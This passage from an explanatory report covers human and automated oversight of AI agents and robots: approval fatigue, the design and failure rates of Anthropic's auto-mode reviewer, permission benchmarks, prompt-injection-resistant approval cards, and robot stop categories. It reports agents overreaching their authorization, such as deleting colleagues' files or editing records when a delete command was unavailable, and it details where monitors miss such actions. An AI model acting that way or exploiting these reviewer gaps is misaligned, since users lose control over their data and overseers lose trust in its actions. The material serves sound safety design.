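That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. An agent that doesn't pause for approval gives its user more opportunity to interrupt, so the rate could rise even if people watched less closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

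Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. Claude itself classified these stops, and the study can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

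Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a user can often restore an earlier version of a file. Across a broader sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a person who steps in after the canteen robot has tipped a jug is too late to prevent the spill. Many users will eventually switch off routine approvals, so builders should make sure the few checkpoints that guard against serious loss stay on.

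### One person and many robots

A canteen chain might want one person to look after robots in several buildings. Researchers who study human–robot interaction call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. If a robot can work unattended for a time $t_u$ and then needs a person for a time $t_a$, the fan-out is

$$N = \frac{t_u}{t_a} + 1.$$

If each robot works for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can manage $18/2 + 1 = 10$ robots. The other nine keep working while the person helps one. Helping those nine in turn takes 18 minutes, so the person returns to the first robot just as it needs help again.

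This is a ceiling, because it assumes that the person is always busy and that the robots' requests never overlap. Real requests bunch together. If both times vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution), each of the ten robots waits about 4 minutes on average for the person. With five robots, the wait is about 1 minute. The time needing attention should also include the time the person takes to work out what is going on. If that adds a minute, the ceiling drops from ten robots to seven. Robots can still be unsafe while they wait, so each one needs a safe state for requests that go unanswered.

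### Staffing for driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the clearest public figures on one group of people supporting a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, though fewer are on the road at once because some are always parked or charging. At 400,000 rides a week, there were about 34 rides for each hour an assistant was on duty.

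The ratio can be this high because the assistants do not watch the cars. A car sends a question, an assistant offers advice, and the car's own software decides whether to follow it. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, published with one from the trucking company Aurora (2026), Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If each request took 20 seconds of attention, each of the 43 cars could ask about once every 14 minutes under the fan-out formula.

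Nobody outside the companies can check how close they come to that limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in. Without that figure, a low number of staff per car could mean either that the cars rarely need help or that the staff are overstretched. The United States has no federal standards for this work, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate.

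The companies' rules on fatigue differ widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, a shuttle company, gives its assistants 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Both companies let tired staff stop. The letters contain no data on how accuracy changes during a shift, which Turan's simulation has to assume.

Quick answers can be wrong. A report from Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice, but it didn't here. The report doesn't establish whether workload, a delayed picture or something else caused the mistake.

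The number of cars per person can grow as the cars improve. Motional, another of the seven companies, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote requests in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. These percentages don't measure how much the total number of requests fell. The remaining requests may also be harder and take longer to answer.

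### Rationing requests for help

A robot can save its supervisor's time by asking only when help is likely to matter. Researchers have developed this idea mostly for training, where a person takes over when the robot struggles and the robot then learns from the correction. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of times the person takes over, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average length of each intervention. If switching takes 30 seconds and helping takes 10, halving the number of requests saves far more than making each one shorter.

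ThriftyDAgger lets the supervisor set a budget, such as requests at 1% of the robot's time steps. The robot then asks for help in two kinds of situation:

- **Novel ones.** Several copies of the controller, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, propose very different movements.
- **Risky ones.** A second network estimates a low chance of completing the task from here, even though the situation is familiar. Threading a ring onto a peg is an example.

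The software sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each so that 1% of the situations the robot has already met lie above it. It hands control back to the robot only when the robot's proposed movements are close to the person's and the estimated risk is below the median. This stricter condition for handing back prevents rapid switching, as it did for Phan and colleagues' rover.

In a test with ten people, each supervised three simulated robots that were placing rings on pegs, and played a card-matching game between requests. For comparison, the same people also watched all three robots continuously, without the game, and decided for themselves when to step in:

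| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person watches and decides | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, ask the person for help when they predict that the robot's movement would differ from the person's. The robots did much better with ThriftyDAgger than under constant watch, even though the people watching had nothing else to do. The test was small, with ten people and a simulated peg task, but the result fits the idea that people are poor at watching several machines at once.

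The budget has to be set carefully for a canteen robot. The robot's model makes a decision twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour, so a 1% budget could mean up to 72 requests an hour. Limiting requests to six an hour would need a budget of about 0.08%, and the software would have to see many situations to estimate the threshold for such rare requests. Requests can also exceed the budget. In one of Hoque and colleagues' experiments, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly 2% in all. A more basic problem is that a budget limits the supervisor's work, not the harm. A robot that has used up its budget may still need help, so mandatory checkpoints have to stay outside the budget.

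ThriftyDAgger's thresholds also depend on the particular controller and task. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate, general-purpose model that estimates from the camera images how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help if the estimate drops sharply over a short period, for example because the robot let go of a cup, or stops rising over a longer one, for example because the robot keeps missing its grip. The same settings worked across four simulated and four real tasks, and the method doesn't need retraining when the controller changes.

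On the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger, SAFE (the failure detector described earlier) and three other methods. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a request and the share of successful runs that did not. At its best setting, Reward-DAgger reached at least 0.96 on all four tasks, higher than any other method. Even at that accuracy, a reliable robot would make many needless requests. If it fails 50 of 1,000 tasks and both shares are 96%, the supervisor gets 48 justified requests and 38 false ones.

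A drop in the progress estimate is also a late signal, because the canteen robot has already let go of the plate by the time the estimate falls. If the robot carries open soup over a diner's shoulder on its way to the right table, the estimate keeps rising and the robot doesn't request help. The method works well for deciding when a person should help a stuck robot, but it doesn't detect danger.

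## Whether reviewers catch bad actions

A well-timed approval request is useless if the person approves everything. The rule for deciding when to ask therefore depends on the share of bad actions that reviewers catch. In a large test, people approving a coding agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the bad ones. An automated reviewer caught 89% in the same test, but it does much worse when the danger depends on something the user didn't say.

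### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

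Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more earlier requests only about 5%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands at a rate that did not change with the length of the session. Anthropic's counts are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
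|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person check the commands that auto mode allowed would have added almost nothing. Testers caught six of those 116 commands, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors were unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people too.

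With so many testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, but the design leaves larger doubts. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The decline from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect a change in who was being tested, because people who click quickly get through more requests and so make up more of the later tests. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. It also has an interest in the result because it makes auto mode, the reviewer that performed better.

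Even so, approval fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation, because these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands from the start. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, made no mistakes until it tired. Shorter queues would therefore prevent only a small part of the testers' misses.

### What carries over to browsers and robots

Reviewers should catch a larger share of bad purchases than the testers caught of bad shell commands, for two reasons. A request to buy a printer part can be written so that anyone understands its effect, but the effect of a shell command (a line of text that tells a computer to run a program) can depend on files that the approval request does not show. The person reviewing the purchase also has their own money at stake, while the testers had nothing of their own to lose.

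In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

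That is more than four times the testers' rate, but the conditions were easier. More than a third of the requests should have been refused, the descriptions were in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Some of the overreach was also harmless. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have welcomed the call.

The results for the other two groups are more discouraging. In one, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven bad ones. These people answered far fewer requests but blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. In the other group, people wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting". They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about and blocked only about 40% of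 all overreach. Asking people less often did not make them refuse more, at least in a session too short to tire them much.

None of these experiments involved a robot. A diner knows whether the meal is over, so diners could plausibly catch most requests to clear half-full plates. An attendant who approves requests from ten canteens by camera is more like the testers, because the attendant sees a long series of similar images, nearly all harmless, and has no stake in the food. The builder should measure the catch rate for each kind of reviewer rather than assume it is 13.6% or 59.6%.

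### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Each action passes through these steps:

1. **Fixed lists.** Reading and searching files needs no review. Neither does editing files inside the project folder, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Auto mode suspends any rule of the user's that would let the agent run arbitrary programs.
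2. **A quick check.** For everything else, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **A slower check.** If the quick check objects, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. **Feedback.** As in Chrome and Cursor, a blocked agent receives the reason and tries another way.
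5. **Return to the person.** After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends.

The reviewer does not receive the agent's explanations because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. Like Chrome's Critic, it does not receive web pages. It does not receive file contents either. The probes described earlier scan both for hostile text.

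The two checks make different errors. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts false stops from 85 per 1,000 ordinary actions to four, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. A builder who cares more about harm than delay could send everything the quick check flags to a person, but would then need enough reviewers to handle about twenty times as many false alarms.

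At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty false stops. A session that reaches the limit has therefore probably gone wrong, so it makes sense to call in the person. But the person then gets the same stream of single requests that the testers approved without reading closely. It would be better to stop the session and show all the blocked actions together, with the reason each was blocked.

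Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The published test results cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for an agent that handles someone's email and shopping.

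Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment. But users chose their own mode, perhaps based on how risky the work was, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

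### Actions the automated reviewer misses

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action by hand.

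In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, around this weakness. It has 128 requests for routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal, but its exact targets or risks are unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

Part of the problem was that edits inside the project folder skip the review, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying records instead and got the same result. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

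Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show what the tasks have in common. They ran the benchmark on newer versions of three coding agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of projects. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

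Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have applied those rules except the user, who knew them. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and resubmitted the same actions:

| Product | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
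|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence stating the task's scope reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold cannot do. For the printer errand, it might be "Cancel only the ink subscription, and leave the photo-storage plan alone." Stating the scope also changed the agents' behaviour: when they repeated the tasks, they proposed no overreach in any of 384 runs. The study took its sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a hurried user's sentence will often be incomplete and incorrect.

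Using a stronger reviewing model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but the stronger model had refused every request that reached the slower check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false stops on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The verdicts also varied between runs. With the standard model, three runs on the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.

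Hiding what the agent has read can also make reviewers miss bad actions, because many commands identify their target only by a number. Reviewing models that were told the scope missed 60% of the overreach in job cancellations when the earlier search results were hidden, and 4% when they were included. The same problem arises on the web, where "cancel subscription 4471" doesn't identify what the user would lose. Search results can contain hostile text, so a careful builder would have ordinary code look up a few facts, such as the subscription's name and price, and give the reviewer only those.

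Codex's reviewer showed another flaw. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. When the scope was stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. Software should enforce any limit the user sets, however small the harm appears.

Auto mode has done better against attackers. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This seems to be mostly due to the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the reviewer switched off. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package disguised as a routine step in a project's instructions, and prefers to keep agents away from data and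 tools that could do harm.

### Ritual or bad design

These results support two opposing conclusions about routine approval. The first is that it is mostly a formality and should be dropped. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, and the experiment suggests that they would also approve most of the dangerous ones, even when they aren't tired. Software catches far more of these and isn't affected by fatigue, and adding a human reviewer after it makes almost no difference.

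Approval requests may even do harm, because they lead people to switch off protection altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all approvals bypassed, and that 62% of users have chosen that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. When users approve out of habit, they also appear responsible for any damage, even though they exercised no judgement.

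The opposing view is that approval fails because it is badly designed. Wang and colleagues argue that products already involve people enough but do it poorly, for example by interrupting a programmer dozens of times during one task. On this view, the 1,053 testers showed that people can't judge a bare command, which is little evidence of how well they judge a request that explains its consequences. In Yan's study, where the descriptions were plain, people blocked most of the overreach. The automated reviewer fails most often at judging what the user meant, which the user knows best.

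Neither side defends repeatedly asking people to approve single harmless steps, and the evidence against that practice is strong. They disagree about the few actions that could cause serious loss. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to measure how often people catch bad actions in real work when the requests are well designed. Perhaps one request in several hundred is wrong in real work, but the experiments so far have used either poor requests or an unnaturally large share of bad actions. Until someone measures this, a builder can reasonably have an automated reviewer check routine actions instead of a person, and use the saved attention to improve the requests that remain.

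### Approving a plan

One improvement is to ask reviewers to approve larger units of work, such as plans. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of Claude's plans. A plan relates the agent's intended actions to the user's goal, and users see it before they start clicking through approval requests.

Users who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them, but the gap in rejection rates does not prove that people catch more errors in plans than in single actions. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have thought of something better, and most single actions deserve approval.

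For the printer errand, the agent might plan to search two named shops for a particular cartridge, buy one for at most $60, and cancel the ink subscription without accepting any offer to stay. The user can see at once if the model number is wrong or if the agent has misunderstood which subscription to cancel. The approved plan also gives an automated reviewer a written scope to check later steps against, which many AmPermBench requests lack.

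An agent may meet an obstacle and depart from its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a survey, recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. Software should hold any step outside the approved plan until the user approves a new one. A purchase still needs its own approval request at checkout, once the shop shows the final price.

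### Showing what an action will do

An approval request can be accurate and still omit what a reviewer needs to spot the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

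They tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
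| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The sentence didn't call this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare it with the limit quoted at the top. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but there were too few people to rule out no gain. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, the last two versions did equally badly, with seven of 30 harmful requests approved.

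However, the best version of the request took 17 seconds longer than the short description and led people to refuse about 6% more of the harmless requests. Assuming, as before, that 2% of orders are wrong, the user's time is worth $30 an hour and each wrong refusal costs $2, the better request is worth using when a mistake would cost more than about $41. The $45 printer part is close to that threshold. For frequent, low-cost actions, the automated reviewer is a better option than a longer request.

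*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace to observe its effects before anyone decides whether to allow it. The command "make clean", for example, normally deletes temporary files, but in a project with an unusual configuration it might delete the source code. Caper records which files the command changed, what secrets it read and what connections it tried to open. A model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

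When harm was hidden inside an innocent-looking tool, Caper let it through in 7.8% of tasks, while six existing systems each let it through in at least 35.3%. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the other systems.

A model makes Caper's decisions, but people can also review observed effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent also receives a summary of what each command did. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

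A browser agent can't test an order first, because the shop's server doesn't support trial runs, but it can show the user the actual basket before ordering. The canteen robot's software could simulate the robot's next movement and show the attendant which objects it will pick up and where it will put them. In both cases, what the reviewer sees comes from the prepared action rather than the agent's summary.

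### Tying approval to the exact action

Attackers can also exploit the approval request. If its wording comes from the web page or from a model that has read the page, someone who controls the page may be able to make a harmful action sound harmless, so that even a careful, sensible reviewer approves it.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, designed an approval request for browser agents that does not depend on such wording. Let $\theta(a)$ be the true details of an action $a$, such as its recipient and amount, and let $I$ be the user's instruction. An ordinary request shows a description

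$$\sigma = f(\text{page label}, \text{model text}),$$

while the card shows

$$\sigma = g(\theta(a), I),$$

which contains nothing that the page or the model wrote as an explanation. The design has five parts:

1. **Marking origins.** The software labels everything the model reads as coming either from the user or from a web page.
2. **Reading the real action.** Just before an action that may be irreversible, ordinary code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form that the browser is about to submit.
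3. **A trusted display.** The browser shows these details in its own window frame, which web pages cannot alter, and "Deny" is the default choice.
4. **Fixed risk rules.** The card carries a warning if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction, or if the user only asked for information and the agent is about to submit something. Actions that match the instruction need a single tap.
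5. **Binding.** The software records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with what actually leaves the browser. If they differ, it stops the action and asks again.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in a working browser with five models, on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
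| Ordinary request | 72% | 77% |
| Action card | 0% | 78% |
| Action card without marked origins | 0% | 77% |

An ordinary request barely helped, but the card stopped every attack with little harm to legitimate work. Marking origins for the model was not essential here, as the last row shows.

However, a simple program took the place of human users. In the tests with the card, it refused every action that carried a warning, which real people would not do. The agents reached the harmful step in 76% of the attacks on the card. If users had refused only 60% of those steps, roughly the rate in Yan's study, about 30% of the attacks would have succeeded, or slightly fewer because the binding stops some without the user's help. The result shows that the card gives an attentive person true information, but it is still unknown how many people would use it.

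The card can also show only what the browser can read. Some shops keep the price on the server, and their order buttons send little more than an order number. Those purchases should have a limit in the payment system, such as a signed mandate, as well as the card.

Binding matters for robots too. After a diner allows the canteen robot to take a plate, someone may put a phone on the plate before the gripper arrives. The robot should compare the plate's position, contents and weight with what it recorded at the time of approval, and ask again if any of these has changed.

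### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers can miss problems even when they have good information. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks.

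In 65 of the 71 tasks, the reviewers went beyond the required check, but they often did the wrong thing, such as running the supplied example again. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, reviewers rated their confidence four or five out of five. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, so a short review would be a better warning sign than low stated confidence.

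Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after one where the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a flawless task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

This suggests planting test errors among real requests. Airport X-ray machines do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags. The software could occasionally show the canteen attendant a recorded image of an untouched meal with a request to clear it. Approving the request would not move anything, just as approving the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment did not run it, and the software would immediately tell the attendant about the mistake.

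Planted errors also measure the catch rate that the rest of the design depends on. If an attendant refuses 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between 39% and 78%. With 60 refusals out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. The errors have to vary and resemble real ones, or people will learn to recognise the tests. Testing also has to continue if alertness fades as quickly as it appeared to in the Python tasks. In that study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may explain some of the gain, but feedback is easy enough to provide that it is worth including.

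Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and preserve their skill at the underlying work. They also recommend adding friction to approvals at important moments so that reviewers don't approve by reflex. They base these recommendations on earlier research and did not test them.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of the benefit of rotating reviewers. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one 5%, replacing reviewers before their fiftieth request would at best reduce the share of dangerous commands missed from 95% to 83%. Rotation is worthwhile once the requests are good enough for a fresh reviewer to catch most errors. The user of a browser agent has no colleague to take over, so the number of requests has to stay small from the start.

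## Stopping, handing over control and resuming

A reviewer may be away when the agent needs approval, and a limit can trip while the canteen arm is holding something. For every limit and checkpoint, the builder has to decide how long the agent waits, what it does when the time runs out, and what has to be true before it resumes. Otherwise, a robot carrying a tray may stand in a doorway until somebody notices.

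### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The robot maker Universal Robots uses them like this:

| Category | How the arm stops | Power afterwards | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes engage | Off | The arm exceeds a safety limit, or a fault occurs |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control | Off once the arm stands still | Emergency stop |
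| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control | On, and the motors hold the position | Protective stop |

A category 0 stop suits faults because it doesn't depend on a working controller. But each joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path.

A sensor, such as the canteen robot's laser scanner, triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas an emergency stop usually starts with a person pressing a button because something has already gone wrong. A canteen that relied on the button to protect diners would need someone to press it before the arm hit them. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes the emergency stop as a complement to other protection and not a safeguard in itself.

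According to *Stop Categories*, several standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, although a Canadian standard also allows category 2. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so they can still move.

The restart procedure also depends on the type of stop. After a category 0 or 1 stop, someone has to remove the danger and switch the arm back on (Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* gives this rule for its arms). After a protective stop, the user can resume a Doosan arm by pushing it, if they have enabled that function and the tool is in a designated zone. This is convenient at a workbench but a poor choice for a canteen, where a passing child could also push the arm. After any stop, the software should discard the queued movements and call the model again with new pictures, because those movements were planned for an earlier scene.

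### A safe state for each task

If the canteen arm is empty, any of the three stops will usually do. If someone has broken the rules and put an open pan of hot soup in its gripper, a category 0 stop could throw the soup over the nearest diner. A category 2 stop can keep the pan level if the robot has room to brake gently, but a pan held over someone's shoulder is safe only for a moment. The safe state is the pan on a flat surface with the arm folded, so the robot has to move again after the stop. It also needs a gripper that stays closed without power, since some grippers loosen when the electricity or air pressure fails.

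Driverless-car engineers use a related term, the minimal risk condition, for a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* points out that this condition may still be too dangerous to count as a safe state. For example, a car that has stopped in the fast lane is not safe.

Walking robots are the hard case, because they need power to stay upright. If the joints lock when the power goes, the robot topples like a pole. For a small initial lean $\theta_0$ and a centre of mass at height $h$, the lean grows roughly as

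$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $h$ = 0.9 m and a lean of 2 degrees, the robot reaches 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If the joints go limp, its knees fold and it comes down sooner.

An emergency stop for such a robot should therefore freeze the arms at once and leave the legs powered until the robot has knelt or sat down. This resembles a category 1 stop with a long controlled phase. Such a stop can't help if the battery fails, so people would have to stay out of reach of a falling robot, which means at least 1.7 m away if the robot is 1.7 m tall. The risk of falling is one good reason to prefer wheels in the canteen, where the robot rolls on a wide base.

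### When permission ends halfway through

A person may also stop a robot because they have changed their mind. For example, a diner who let the robot take a half-full plate might say "wait" when the plate is already in the air. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) treats this separately from a fault or a hazard. The robot no longer has permission for what it is doing, even though nothing is broken and nobody is in danger. Stopping midway can itself create a risk, so industrial teams should approve in advance a way to exit each action.

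The robot has three possible exits:

- **Hold** the current position. This works if the load is stable and nobody is underneath it, and it gives people time to decide.
- **Retreat** to the last safe position. The plate goes back in front of the diner, or a half-tipped jug returns upright.
- **Finish the step** if both holding and retreating would be worse. If a kitchen worker has already taken hold of the plate at the hatch, the robot should let go of it.

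Finishing a step needs the tightest limits because the robot continues doing something a person has just forbidden. The builder should list the few steps the robot may finish and set a maximum duration for each. It makes sense for the fallback controller to carry out the exit, since the person may have withdrawn permission because the learned model was behaving oddly. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

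Regulators also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they drove into construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A car on a freeway when such an order takes effect still has to drive to an exit.

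### Answering a question and driving from a distance

Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse. In remote assistance, a person gives the advice described earlier while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. Remote driving is a full takeover because the person steers and brakes.

Waymo and Aurora use only assistance in normal operation. Tesla, in a letter published with Aurora's, describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The car must be stationary when the operator takes control, its software checks the connection first, and its speed cannot exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

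With remote assistance, the vehicle stays safe while it waits for an answer, but a wrong answer can still cause harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the school-bus incident mentioned earlier. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

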